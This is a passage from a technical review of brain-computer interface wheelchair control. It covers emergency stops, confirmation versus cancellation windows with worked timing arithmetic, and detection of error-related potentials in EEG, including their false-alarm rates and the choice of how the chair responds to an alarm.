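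Single-switch users could wait a long time to stop if they had to choose an option from the scanning display. On the chairs Quantum Rehab describes, a second press of the switch stops a latched chair immediately. The *R Net Owners Manual* (2025) gives a scanning order that changes once the chair is driving forward, so that "reverse" comes up at every second step for most of the cycle.

### The emergency switch and reverse

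Sunrise Medical requires a separate emergency-stop switch on both sip-and-puff and head-array chairs. A short press stops all movement if the chair is driving. If the chair is still, the same press opens a menu or moves to another function, and holding the switch for a second puts the controls to sleep.

For head arrays, the manual specifies a "normally closed" switch. Current flows through it until the user presses it, so a broken wire or loose plug stops the chair just as a press does. According to another wheelchair manual, *S-636 / S-646*, choosing latched driving reverses the polarity of the switch socket for the same reason. Permobil's *Power Platform R-net LCD (CJSM2)* (2024) describes a warning symbol that flashes if someone operates or disconnects the switch.

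The emergency stop switch only helps someone who has a second reliable movement to press it with. Sunrise Medical's system can run without the switch, but the chair then has no emergency stop. According to the manual, the healthcare professional who sets up the chair decides whether to leave it out. People with the fewest usable movements are the most likely to go without the switch, and they also need latching most.

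After stopping, the user still has to get back to the junction. Head-array users have to switch into reverse first, and Sunrise Medical offers several ways to do this. In one, the user presses a separate switch to change direction. In another, the user presses the rear pad, releases it and presses it again within about two seconds, and the chair drives the other way. If the user waits longer, the setting goes back to what it was.

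This second method saves a switch press, but someone who briefly lets go of the pad and presses it again to continue forward would start reversing. A clinician can adjust the two-second period, but shortening it to reduce these errors makes reverse harder for a slow user to select.

### Confirming a choice or cancelling it

Many BCI users can't press an emergency switch, so preventing a wrong movement matters more for them. One way is to ask for confirmation before the chair moves, as Iturrate and colleagues did. Another is a cancellation window, in which the chair announces its next movement and makes it after a few seconds unless the user cancels.

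Confirmation takes an extra command for every guess, while a cancellation window takes one only when the guess is wrong. But if the guess is wrong and an exhausted user doesn't respond, a chair that needs confirmation stays put, while one with a cancellation window sets off in the wrong direction. Cancellation windows therefore suit people who can cancel quickly and reliably.

### Slow destination choice with a faster stop

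In *A Brain Controlled Wheelchair to Navigate in Familiar Environments*, Rebsamen, Guan and colleagues (2010) tested their wheelchair with stored destinations. The user chooses a destination with a slow BCI and stops the chair with a faster one. While the chair stood still, a screen showed nine options, and the user chose one by P300. The software averaged each option's scores over the last eight rounds of flashes and accepted the option with the best average only if that average passed a threshold tuned to the user. Five healthy men aged 22 to 36 each made 30 selections while travelling between floors of a building. A selection took about 15 seconds on average, and none of the 150 was wrong.

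Rebsamen and colleagues calculated that, when nobody was using the menu, it would send the chair to a random destination about every 85 seconds, so they added a lock similar to the keypad lock on a mobile phone. The user selects the lock button twice to lock the menu and enters a sequence of three options to unlock it. Rebsamen and colleagues estimated that an unattended menu would unlock itself about once every 20 hours. At 15 seconds per selection, a user needs about 45 seconds to unlock the menu before choosing a destination.

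Once the chair was moving, the software switched to a stop signal, and the researchers tested two kinds. The faster P300 version kept the flashing buttons but made only "stop" active. It used three rounds of flashes instead of eight, and a lower threshold. The other used motor imagery.

| Stop signal | People tested | Average time to issue a stop | False stops | Distance travelled at 0.5 metres per second |
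|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast P300 | 5 | 6.0 seconds | 1.2 per minute | 3.0 metres |
| Motor imagery | 2 | 4.9 seconds | None | 2.5 metres |

The motor-imagery result looks better, but Rebsamen and colleagues chose those two people because earlier training had taught them to move a cursor within a couple of seconds. The resting test for false stops lasted only five minutes per person. Driving the chair in circles at half a metre per second did not significantly change the performance of either signal, so motion did not seem to be a problem.

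The paper gives the distance travelled before a stop as 1.5 metres, but five seconds at half a metre per second is 2.5 metres. Even 1.5 metres would be too far in an emergency. The chair also had an ultrasonic sensor that stopped it when an obstacle came within 50 centimetres. The brain-operated stop is more useful for someone who has changed their mind or noticed that the chair is heading for the wrong room.

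After the obstacle sensor stopped the chair, the user could resume the trip or choose another route or destination. For an earlier prototype, Rebsamen, Burdet and colleagues proposed in *A Brain-Controlled Wheelchair Based on P300 and Path Guidance* asking the user whether to wait, go round the obstacle or call for help. They thought a person would judge the situation better than inexpensive sensors could.

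After a false stop, the user has to choose the destination again from the slow menu, which adds to the delay of the pause itself. Rebsamen and colleagues simulated a 50-metre trip that takes 100 seconds of driving. It took 112 seconds on average without false stops and 128 seconds with the fast P300 stop. An extra 16 seconds seems reasonable for being able to stop at all, though having to choose the same room again several times a day would be annoying.

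Kaufmann, Herweg and Kübler (2014), in *Toward brain-computer interface based wheelchair control utilizing tactually-evoked event-related potentials*, point out that stopping is the only way to intervene in this design. A user who wants a different room has to stop the chair and make a new selection, which takes about 20 seconds, before driving back.

One brain-computer interface includes a "backward" command. Pairs of vibrating pads on the thighs, abdomen and neck stand for left, right, forward and backward, and the user concentrates on the pair for the direction they want. This leaves their eyes free to watch the surroundings. Each command moves the chair one metre or turns it 45 degrees, so one correct command can undo one mistake. Eleven of 15 healthy participants steered a virtual wheelchair to all four checkpoints in a simulated building. The small steps keep one wrong command from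 causing a long wrong trip, but they demand a lot of concentration, since even the shortest route took 16 commands.

### When is it worth asking first?

Confirmation takes time on every choice, while undoing takes time only after a wrong one. Let c be the time a confirmation takes, p the accuracy of the original choice, and u the time needed to undo a wrong move. We leave out of u the time for choosing again, because the user has to do that either way. If the confirmation is always correct, asking first saves time when

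c < (1 − p) × u

If a confirmation takes 5 seconds and undoing a wrong move takes 60, then at 80% accuracy, skipping confirmation loses an expected 0.2 × 60 = 12 seconds per choice, so asking is worthwhile. At 95% accuracy, the expected loss is 3 seconds, so asking wastes time. The break-even accuracy is about 92%.

Confirmations go wrong too. Let m be the share of wrong choices that the confirmation accepts, and f the share of correct choices that it rejects. If one selection takes s seconds, each attempt takes s + c seconds, plus another u seconds whenever a wrong choice gets through. An attempt succeeds only if the choice is correct and the confirmation accepts it. The average time to get the chair moving in the right direction is therefore

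[s + c + (1 − p) × m × u] / [p × (1 − f)]

Without confirmation, it is [s + (1 − p) × u] / p. The table uses 15 seconds for s, from Rebsamen and colleagues, and keeps the 5 and 60 seconds from the example.

| Confirmation | Average time if choices are 80% accurate | Average time if choices are 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Always correct | 25.0 seconds | 21.1 seconds |
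| Wrong 10% of the time | 29.4 seconds | 23.7 seconds |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 35.0 seconds | 27.1 seconds |

When a BCI is 80% accurate, confirming its commands saves time only if the confirmation is right at least 82% of the time. Confirming through the same BCI would therefore take slightly more time than it saved. This assumes that errors in the command and the confirmation are independent, which they may not be if both signals come through the same electrodes. A different, more reliable signal, such as the jaw clench in Tang and colleagues' wheelchair, is better for confirmation.

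Confirmation also reduces wrong departures. In the 80% column, a chair without confirmation sets off the wrong way once for every four correct departures. With a confirmation that is wrong 20% of the time, this falls to once for every 16. Someone who lives near a staircase might accept an extra second or so of delay to reduce that risk.

The two kinds of confirmation error also cause different delays. At 80% accuracy, accepting 10% of wrong choices adds 1.5 seconds to the average time, while rejecting 10% of correct ones adds 2.8 seconds. Each wrong acceptance causes a longer delay than each wrong rejection, but there are four times as many correct choices to reject. A confirmation step strict enough to prevent every wrong departure can therefore easily make the chair slower than one with no confirmation step.

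The same formula works for a cancellation window, where c is the length of the window, m is the share of wrong choices that the user fails to cancel in time, and f is the share of correct choices that a false alarm cancels. Rebsamen and colleagues' motor-imagery stop took 4.9 seconds on average, so perhaps half of a user's attempts to cancel would come too late for a five-second window. With m at 50% and no false alarms, the average at 80% accuracy is 32.5 seconds, hardly better than with no window.

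A longer window would let the user catch more mistakes but delay every trip. If all the likely routes start the same way, the chair can set off during the window, as Sinyukov and Padır's wheelchair did while its user was still choosing. The window then adds no delay when the choice is correct, and the average in this example falls to 26.3 seconds.

It would make sense for the wheelchair to ask for confirmation only when a mistake is likely or hard to undo. With the times above, a wheelchair that estimates the probability of each destination could ask when the chosen door's probability was below 92% and otherwise drive on. For a wrong turn that takes only 15 seconds to undo, the threshold would fall to 67%. The wheelchair should probably always ask before entering a lift. This approach depends on accurate estimates, because a wheelchair that assigned a 95% probability to the wrong door would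 skip the question when the user needed it.

### Recent tests with robot arms and a keyboard

In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) combined a cancellation window with eye tracking. Eighteen healthy people wore a headset that displayed labels over their view of the room. They selected an object by looking at it for three seconds, then used motor imagery to choose "Place" or "Use". A robot arm carried out the chosen action.

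Users could cancel the object selection by looking away before the software had chosen an action. Once it had chosen one, a five-second countdown began, and looking away during the countdown switched to the other action. Because there were only two actions, switching always corrected a wrong choice, so the user didn't need to repeat the EEG selection.

The decoder was 70% accurate in offline tests and 86% accurate when people used the full system. Looking away may account for some of this improvement, but the online system also waited for three identical predictions in a row before choosing an action. If the predictions were independent, that rule alone would raise accuracy from 70% to about 89%. Predictions from overlapping stretches of EEG are not independent, so the rule probably helped less than that. The experiment doesn't separate the rule's effect from the effect of looking away.

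All 18 participants completed the three household tasks, which included putting a plate in an oven. Twice, the robot failed to put the mug away and the user had to repeat the command. Zhang and colleagues kept the EEG to spread the work across two kinds of input, but they note that eye tracking alone could have handled every input. Someone with good control of their gaze might therefore not need the BCI.

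This way of cancelling would need changes for a wheelchair. Someone using a robot arm can keep looking at the cup, but a driver has to look around, and a glance at an approaching person could turn a correct "left" into "right". It would be safer if looking away stopped the chair or returned it to the previous choice. Switching to the opposite action also works only with two options, so it couldn't be used with a menu of nine rooms.

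In *NeuroCommitSSM*, Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) tried to replace explicit confirmation with an estimate of whether the user is ready for the robot to act. They recorded EEG, muscle activity and eye movements from 32 people doing everyday tasks, such as picking up a bottle. Their software calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1. It sends a start signal only when the score stays above a threshold for several readings in a row, and resets when the score drops below a lower threshold.

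With all three signals, the software gave 0.75 false start signals per 1,000 readings taken at rest, or about one every five and a half minutes at four readings per second. But it gave a start signal in only about 30% of trials, and in about 18% with EEG alone. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a user would need on average three or four attempts per action with all three signals and five or six with EEG alone.

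Sultan and colleagues also replayed 42 recorded trials through a real robot arm. When only the readiness score controlled starting, the arm started while the person was at rest in five trials (11.9%). The full system also required a steady view of the target and a clear path, and could help create these conditions before starting. It reduced false starts to one trial (2.4%) and raised the success rate from 40.5% to 97.6%. Both versions used the readiness score, so the improvement in this test came from checking the scene. Because the signals were recordings, users could not react to what the arm did.

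A wheelchair could use a readiness score before setting off, because missing a start command only delays the user. The same caution would be dangerous for a stop command. If the chair detected a stop signal only 30% of the time, the user would be left repeating it while the chair kept moving. Stopping therefore needs a lower threshold than starting, even if that causes some false alarms.

In *RSVP Keyboard with Inquiry Preview*, Peters, Celik and colleagues (2025) tested whether an extra input helps people type. In the standard version of their keyboard, the user selects letters by EEG. The new version adds a preview that the user can respond to with a switch. The software combines the switch input with the EEG and a language model. Four people with disabilities helped design it.

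The preview and switch tended to make typing worse for the 24 people without disabilities, though some typed better with them. Speed suffered more consistently than accuracy. The experiment also included one potential end user, a man with incomplete locked-in syndrome, which leaves a person almost completely paralysed but aware. He typed fastest and most accurately with the preview and switch and rated them favourably, but preferred the standard keyboard. A wheelchair should probably let its user turn off a confirmation step, even one that makes the user faster.

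## Error-related potentials: the signal and how reliably it is detected

Users must give another deliberate command to confirm or cancel a movement, but they also react to mistakes involuntarily. One such reaction, the error-related potential (ErrP), appears in a person's EEG within about half a second after they notice an error. It requires no training or extra effort from the user. A wheelchair that could detect it would get an early warning of a wrong turn, but false alarms are the main obstacle.

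### The brain's response to an error

The review *Errare machinale est* (2014) traces the signal to experiments in the early 1990s, in which people had to respond quickly and sometimes made the wrong choice. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a wrong response, a negative wave appeared over the front and centre of the scalp. A positive wave followed, farther back on the head, and researchers have linked it to awareness of the error. The negative wave probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the brain near the midline. Electrodes on the midline near the top of the head, labelled FCz and Cz, usually pick it up best.

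The response depends on who made the mistake and how the person finds out. The timings below come from that review and from *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022).

| Situation | Example | Typical waves, in milliseconds after the event |
|---|---|---|
| The user slips | They puff instead of sipping | Negative at 50–100, positive at 200–500 |
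| The user sees feedback on their choice | The screen shows that they picked the wrong room | Negative at 200–300 |
| The machine misreads a command | The user commands "left" and the chair turns right | Positive at 200, negative at 250, positive at 320, negative at 450 |
| The user watches a machine make a mistake | The chair drives itself towards the wrong door | Positive at 200, negative at 260, positive at 330 for a cursor; positive at 300, negative at 400 for a robot |

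These are only rough guides. Fidêncio and colleagues could not find a fixed waveform for each type of error, and even similar tasks produced peaks at different times.

People tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they watch a device than when they control it. When a wheelchair drives itself to a chosen room, the user is only watching, so the signal may be weaker in these designs, where one wrong choice also takes the user furthest. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) also describes experiments in which boredom or a demanding second task reduced the response.

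Rare events also produce brain responses, including the P300, so some of what looks like an ErrP could be a response to surprise. *Errare machinale est* cites experiments in which 40% or 50% of the machine's actions were wrong. The ErrPs were similar in shape to those evoked by rare errors but smaller, so rarity affects the signal without fully explaining it. This is a problem for users with unreliable interfaces, who have the most errors to correct and may produce the weakest signals.

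The response can occur even when the person has not given a command. In *Detecting unacceptable behavior of an autonomous vehicle using electroencephalography*, Bertheau and Herrmann showed 33 people a simulated self-driving car turning left through oncoming traffic. A negative EEG wave between 251 and 431 milliseconds was larger when the car acted against the viewer's judgement. A wheelchair user who sees the chair choose the wrong door is in a similar position.

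### From electrodes to an alarm

Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and colleagues (2020), in *Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials*, built a detector that runs continuously, as a wheelchair's would have to. Participants steered a robot arm towards a target by moving one hand. In 30% of trials, the software took over partway, stopped the arm and raised it five centimetres. If the software then detected an error-related potential, it lowered the arm and returned control to the participant.

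The system records from 61 electrodes on the scalp and three around the eyes. ErrPs are slow waves of a few millionths of a volt, so the software keeps only frequencies between 1 and 10 cycles per second. It also subtracts the estimated effect of eye movements.

Next, the software takes the latest 450 milliseconds of EEG. At 500 readings per second from each scalp electrode, this window contains about 13,700 voltages. The software compresses them into 412 numbers that preserve 99% of the variation. A classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of error.

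The researchers set the classifier's weights using recordings from 15 able-bodied people in an earlier experiment. The recordings included 1,059 segments after errors and 2,475 from normal movement. Each error segment began 300 milliseconds after the error, so the pattern the classifier is trained to detect ends about 750 milliseconds after the error.

The software moves the window forward by 18 milliseconds and repeats the calculation. It registers an error if the probability exceeds a threshold in two consecutive windows. It would typically do so about 0.77 seconds after the error, when a wheelchair moving at half a metre per second has travelled almost 40 centimetres. The brain-operated stops that Rebsamen and colleagues tested took five to six seconds.

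Many detectors need long calibration because the classifier has to learn each user's brain signals. Lopes-Dias and colleagues adjusted only the detection threshold. It started at 0.7 for everyone, and after each of the first three blocks the researchers chose the value that maximised the share of error trials detected multiplied by the share of correct trials without an alarm. Each block lasted less than five minutes and contained nine errors. This method still requires knowing when the errors happened, so a wheelchair user would first need a short practice session with planned mistakes.

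Newer detectors often use neural networks. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes one tested on 12 people who watched a robot. Each person's classifier was trained on the other 11 people's signals, in segments that began when the person saw the result of the robot's action. *ERP-XTTN* (2026) is also designed to classify signals from people outside the training data, but its two ErrP datasets come from cursor tasks with six and eleven people. Better classifiers for such tasks may help wheelchair users, but results from these tasks do not show how often a detector would raise false alarms during a drive.

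### Counting false alarms

Two rates describe how reliable a detector is:

sensitivity = errors detected / all errors

false-alarm rate = error-free cases that trigger an alarm / all error-free cases

Lowering the threshold generally raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Overall accuracy can hide this trade-off. In the 13 human-robot studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. In most of these studies, the robot made a mistake in 20% to 35% of trials, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right in 65% to 80% of them.

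A screen task usually gives the detector one decision to make after each movement. A wheelchair that monitors its user continuously makes many decisions a second. Suppose it checks ten independent windows a second, each with a 1% false-alarm rate:

10 windows per second × 60 seconds × 0.01 = 6 false alarms per minute

If the wheelchair makes one real mistake every ten minutes, its user gets 60 false alarms for each mistake. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36,000 windows.

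In practice, windows usually overlap. In Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector, neighbouring windows share 432 of their 450 milliseconds, so false alarms come in clusters. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to 0.01% if windows were independent, but it helps much less when they overlap this much. The share of one-second intervals with at least one false alarm is therefore a more useful measure than the rate per window.

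### Error signals after a spinal cord injury

Keyl, Schneiders and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in Characteristics of Error-Related Potentials*, compared 11 people with spinal cord injuries with 11 able-bodied people of the same sex and similar age. Participants moved a shoulder joystick up or forward to match a symbol on a screen, then saw which movement the system had supposedly registered. In half the runs, this feedback did not depend on their movement and showed an error in 15% to 25% of trials.

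The two groups' waves had a similar shape, with peaks in the control group at 181, 254 and 347 milliseconds. The injured group's waves were smaller. The average voltage at FCz was 1.29 microvolts around the last peak, compared with 2.79 in the control group, and −0.27 around the negative peak, compared with −1.55. In the injured group, only the last wave differed significantly between error and correct feedback, so a classifier has fewer differences to use.

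The injury may not be the whole explanation. In the runs with true feedback, the injured participants made the wrong movement in a median of 47.9% of trials, compared with 28.8% for the control group. That difference was not statistically significant, but frequent errors do produce smaller ErrPs. Nine of the 11 injured participants also took medication, whereas the control group excluded anyone who took it regularly. The size of the waves did not correlate significantly with the level of the injury or the time since it. Keyl and colleagues did not test a detector.

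Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested eight people with spinal cord injuries and eight able-bodied people. The injured group had smaller error-related potentials (ErrPs) on average, but four of the eight had ErrPs much like those of the able-bodied group, and the other four had no clear ErrP. A designer would therefore have to test each user rather than assume that everyone with an injury has a weaker signal.

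The table gives the results after the researchers had fixed each person's threshold. The last row averages the individual rates they published.

| | Spinal cord injury | Able-bodied |
|---|---|---|
| Error trials with an alarm within 1.5 seconds of the error | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Error trials with such an alarm and none before the error | 46.9% | 56.4% |
| Correct trials with no alarm | 71.9% | 77.9% |
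| One-second intervals with a false alarm in correct trials | 18% | 15% |

By the stricter measure in the second row, the detector beat chance only for the participants with clear ErrPs, who were four of the eight injured participants and seven of the eight able-bodied ones.

The false alarms would make continuous use impractical at these settings. At an 18% rate, about 11 seconds of every minute contain a false alarm. Individual rates in the injured group ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 7 to 22 seconds per minute. The best able-bodied participant had a rate of 2.3%, which is still more than one false alarm a minute. At 18%, if the seconds are independent, a 20-second drive would be free of false alarms only about 2% of the time.

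The researchers chose thresholds for trials lasting about two seconds. A wheelchair could use a stricter threshold but would then miss more real errors. Participants didn't experience the false alarms, because the software acted only on alarms after a real error. Lopes-Dias and colleagues expect frequent false alarms to make people lose interest or ignore the feedback, which could change their ErrPs.

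In tests on the recordings, classifiers trained on each participant's own brain signals still performed at chance level for two injured participants and one able-bodied participant. The experiment required working arms and excluded people on ventilators and people with major spasms, so it left out many of the people most likely to need a brain-controlled wheelchair.

### Why a moving wheelchair is harder

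When a cursor jumps the wrong way, the computer can record the moment of the error. The robot arm in Lopes-Dias and colleagues' study moved continuously, but its errors also began abruptly. A wheelchair heading for the wrong door may start along a path that could lead to either door. The user may take a second or two to realise where it is going, and nobody else can tell exactly when they do.

Small timing differences matter because the waves are short. In Keyl and colleagues' control group, the negative wave lasted only 74 milliseconds, and a positive wave followed immediately. If a researcher marks the start of an error 75 milliseconds too early or too late, the training data will have the wrong part of the response where the negative wave should be. A detector that slides a window along the EEG can detect a new error without being given its start time, but researchers still need well-timed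 examples to train it.

Users could mark the moment of an error themselves. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) timed the brain response in error trials from the participant's button press and found a negative wave at about 200 milliseconds and a positive one near 300. Correct trials involved no press, so some of the difference between error and correct trials could come from the movement of pressing the button. Many wheelchair users who need a BCI also could not press a button.

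Driving also disturbs the recording. Bumps can shift the electrodes and cables, and the driver's neck muscles and eyes produce electrical signals much stronger than an ErrP. *An Empirical Model-Based Algorithm for Removing Motion-Caused Artifacts* describes EEG recordings from five people on three powered wheelchairs driven at six kilometres per hour over marble, concrete, carpet, brick and road. These recordings were for motor imagery, but an ErrP detector would have to work on the same surfaces.

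### Recordings on a powered wheelchair

Researchers at the University of Padua recorded ErrPs under much gentler conditions. In *Error Potential detection during driving operations of a powered wheelchair*, Costaglioli (2022) had ten healthy people drive at 0.8 kilometres per hour while the software reversed 25% of their turn commands. Shielded cables reduced interference from the motors. To limit eye movements, the drivers stared at a cross in front of them and steered using peripheral vision.

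Cattabriga (2023), in *Analysis of EEG Signals for the Detection of Erroneous Commands*, used a similar set-up with nine healthy people aged 22 to 26. Each press of a gamepad button turned the wheelchair about 75 degrees, and the software reversed one to four turns per run. On average, a reversed turn produced a positive wave 0.17 seconds after the driver could probably feel the turn, a negative wave at 0.37 seconds and another positive wave at 0.64 seconds.

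The classifier used one to three electrodes per person. In the first test, Cattabriga gave it the estimated moment when each turn became noticeable. The classifier detected 68.1% of the reversed turns and raised false alarms after 19.7% of the correct ones. The thesis lists the 68.1% as specificity because correct turns are its positive class.

Suppose a wheelchair with this detector gets one turn in ten wrong. In 100 turns, the detector would catch about 7 of the 10 errors and raise about 18 false alarms after the 90 correct turns, so only about 28% of its alarms would follow an actual error.

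Even these rates are uncertain because each person experienced between 8 and 32 reversed turns, and only the last 30% of their trials were available for testing. Some individual results may therefore rest on two or three errors. Cattabriga also chose the electrodes by looking at each person's brain responses.

The second test was more realistic. The turn became noticeable 0.29 to 0.40 seconds after the button press, depending on the driver, and a detector on a real wheelchair would have to work without the exact delay. Cattabriga therefore slid the window across the 1.2 seconds after each press. The individual results average to a sensitivity of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. The test covered only the moments after a turn command, so it can't show how many false alarms the detector would raise in a long, straight corridor.

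One driver's brain response was almost the same for correct and reversed turns. Cattabriga suggests that the driver had come to expect errors and was surprised when the wheelchair turned correctly. Someone who uses an unreliable wheelchair every day might react the same way.

Eye movements were another problem, despite the cross. The median correlation between the signal at FCz and the eye electrode was 0.90 before cleaning. Subtracting the average of all electrodes lowered it to 0.42. A more thorough method lowered it to 0.31, but Cattabriga considered that method unsuitable for live use. A driver who looked around normally would probably add more interference.

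In the same experiment, people also steered continuously with the gamepad's stick. For these runs, the researchers estimated when each reversed turn became noticeable, but this did not reliably line up the brain responses. A clear ErrP shape appeared for every driver only after the researchers shifted each error trial by hand so that its negative peak fell at 0.4 seconds. Averaging random noise after lining up its lowest points also produces a dip, so the averaged dip is weak evidence for an ErrP. The researchers did not test a detector in this analysis.

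### Errors during other real movements

ErrPs may be detectable in a real vehicle. Zhang, Chavarriaga and Khaliliardali (2015), in *EEG-based decoding of error-related brain activity in a real-world driving task*, tested 22 people in a car simulator and eight in a real car. Before an intersection, a display showed a direction, and the software used the driver's EEG to infer whether that direction matched the turn they intended. The display gave the software a known moment to look for the response. A wheelchair could likewise show its next turn before making it. It would then have to check for an ErrP only a few times per trip, which would avoid most of the false alarms from continuous monitoring.

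People can also feel an error, as they would when a wheelchair swings the wrong way. In *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, eight people wore a powered brace that moved their right arm and sometimes briefly reversed direction. They recognised these errors very well, but noticing an error does not guarantee a clear ErrP. In the first person whose data the researchers analysed, the reversals produced a P300 but no strong ErrP, perhaps because the two overlapped. On further analysis, the researchers found strong ErrPs in some of the others.

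More recent work hasn't settled how well detection would work on a wheelchair. All 13 studies in Achanccaray and colleagues' 2026 review took place in laboratories, and the two that involved wheelchair navigation relied on simulation. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* also relies on simulation.

Training might strengthen the response to errors that are hard to notice. Neuroscience News' *BCI Neurofeedback Amplifies Brainwaves to Detect Micro-Errors* describes a study in which people received live feedback on the positive wave of their ErrP and became better at detecting subtle errors in movement. That could help with a wheelchair that drifts slowly off course, but one of the ErrP's main advantages is that users don't have to learn it, and training would remove that advantage.

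Implants may offer an earlier signal than the ErrP, which appears only after the person has noticed an error. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, use activity in the brain's movement area that comes before an error.

### What an error signal leaves out

Even a perfect ErrP detector would report only that something seemed wrong to the user. If the wheelchair chooses the right-hand of two possible doors and the user is reacting to that choice, the left door is the only alternative. With five equally likely doors, ruling out one leaves four. Identifying one door out of five takes 2.32 bits, of which the error signal provides only 0.32, so the user still has to supply the other two.

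Other systems get the missing information elsewhere. *Errare machinale est* describes P300 typing systems that replace a rejected letter with the second most likely one, based on the original P300 data. In a drilling task that Achanccaray and colleagues review, an ErrP triggered the correction, but the human supervisor used hand gestures to show the robot the right target.

The signal also doesn't identify what the user objected to. A user who wants the right-hand door might react because the wheelchair is too close to the frame, or because they have just puffed when they meant to sip. Someone stepping into the corridor could cause a P300 that the detector misclassifies as an ErrP. In all three cases the wheelchair has the correct destination, and changing it would create a new error.

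## How a detected error signal changes the wheelchair's course

A detected ErrP is evidence that the user noticed something wrong, but the designer still has to decide how the wheelchair responds. Suppose the chair is turning towards the right-hand door when the software detects an ErrP. The chair could stop, slow down, undo the last command or head for the next most likely door. It could also lower the probability it assigns to the right-hand door and carry on until more evidence arrives, or finish the trip as planned and use the ErrP to make a better guess next time. The best response depends on how often the detections are false and how often the chair was wrong to begin with.

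### When switching to the other door helps

Switching is the easiest response to analyse when there are only two doors. Let p be the probability that the wheelchair has inferred the correct door, s the detector's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. If the chair switches after every alarm, it ends up at the correct door either because it chose correctly and no alarm followed, or because it chose wrongly and the detector caught the mistake:

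accuracy after switching = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)s

Without switching, the accuracy is p. Switching therefore helps only when

(1 − p)s > pf

The left side is the share of trips that switching rescues, and the right side is the share it spoils.

The table uses a sensitivity of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, close to what Cattabriga measured after a slow-moving wheelchair turned.

| Correct door before switching | Correct door after switching | Share of alarms that are false |
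|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 30% |
| 70% | 77% | 40% |
| 80% | 78% | 53% |
| 90% | 79% | 72% |

If a wheelchair choosing between two doors switches whenever the detector signals an error, it reaches the right door only when the detector is right. With a detector that catches 70% of wrong guesses and raises false alarms on 20% of correct ones, the chair's final accuracy is therefore between 70% and 80%, however accurate its first guesses were. The break-even point is a first-guess accuracy of p = s/(s + f), where s is the detector's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate, which here gives 78%. For a chair that starts at 90%, switching corrects 7 of the 10 wrong guesses in 100 junctions but reverses 18 correct ones, so the chair ends up at the wrong door 21 times instead of 10. At the same sensitivity, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 8% before switching helped this chair.

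Switching is less useful with more doors, because the second most likely door may be wrong too. If that door is right in only half of the cases where the first guess was wrong, switching corrects half as many wrong guesses, and the break-even accuracy drops to 64%.

The same condition applies to undoing a command. Ma and colleagues' equation for typing with a backspace gave 1/(2p − 1) selections per correct result, where p is the accuracy of a selection. If software automatically undoes a selection after each alarm, the user no longer has to undo the errors it catches, but has to repeat the correct selections it removes by mistake. The equation becomes

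n = 1 + pf × n + (1 − p)[s × n + (1 − s) × 2n]

With the same detector, automatic undo reduces the number of selections per correct result from 5 to 2.8 at 60% accuracy but raises it slightly, from 1.67 to 1.72, at 80%. The two versions need the same number of selections when (1 − p)s = pf, as before. So automatic undo is most useful to people with unreliable interfaces, provided their frequent errors have not weakened their ErrPs too much. The equation leaves out the time a wheelchair needs to drive back.

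### Slowing down, asking or waiting for more evidence

If the chair guesses the right door 90% of the time, a detected error signal raises the probability that it has chosen the wrong one from 10% to 28%. That is enough to justify asking the user whether the door is right, but not enough to justify turning away from it.

Suppose a confirmation takes 5 seconds and is always correct, and a wrong turn wastes 60 seconds. Over 100 junctions, asking after each of the ErrP detector's 25 alarms takes 125 seconds and prevents seven wrong turns, which saves 420 seconds, or 295 net. Asking at every junction takes 500 seconds and prevents all ten wrong turns, which saves 600 seconds, or 100 net. The detector therefore increases the net saving even though most of its alarms are false. This assumes that the alarm comes before the chair has travelled far.

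A false alarm disrupts the user even less if the chair only slows down. Halving its speed for two seconds delays them by about one second. If the alarm is correct, slowing down gives the user more time to send a command, though they still have to send it. Stopping gives them the most time, but a chair that stops for every false alarm would be tiresome to use, and someone with a slow interface may need several seconds to restart it.

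A wheelchair that tracks the probability of each possible goal can treat the alarm like any other noisy command. With two doors, an alarm divides the odds of the current door by s/f, which is 3.5 here. If the current door is the right-hand one and its odds are 9 to 1, they fall to about 2.6 to 1, so its probability drops from 90% to 72% and the chair keeps going. If the probability had started at 70%, it would fall to 40% and the chair would switch doors. The chair therefore switches only when the break-even condition holds. A second, independent alarm would bring the original 90% down to 42%, but software should not count a burst of overlapping alarms as several independent ones.

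The absence of an alarm would also change the belief, raising it from 90% to 96%, because the detector would probably have caught a mistake. But half of the people with spinal cord injuries whom Lopes-Dias and colleagues tested had no clear ErrP. For them, an alarm is about as likely after a correct choice as after a wrong one, so neither an alarm nor its absence should change the belief. If the software used another person's sensitivity for such a user, it would raise its belief in the wrong door when no alarm occurred.

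### A robot that switched after every alarm

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), tested automatic switching on Baxter, an industrial robot. A light showed the participant which of two objects was correct. The robot then moved its arm sideways to reveal its choice, which the researchers had programmed to be correct 70% of the time. The software collected 800 milliseconds of EEG and took up to 30 milliseconds to classify it. If it detected an ErrP, the robot switched to the other object.

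Five people took part in the live version. The published results cover four, because the fifth was meditating during the experiment. None had trained for the task, and each began correcting the robot after providing only 50 trials for the classifier.

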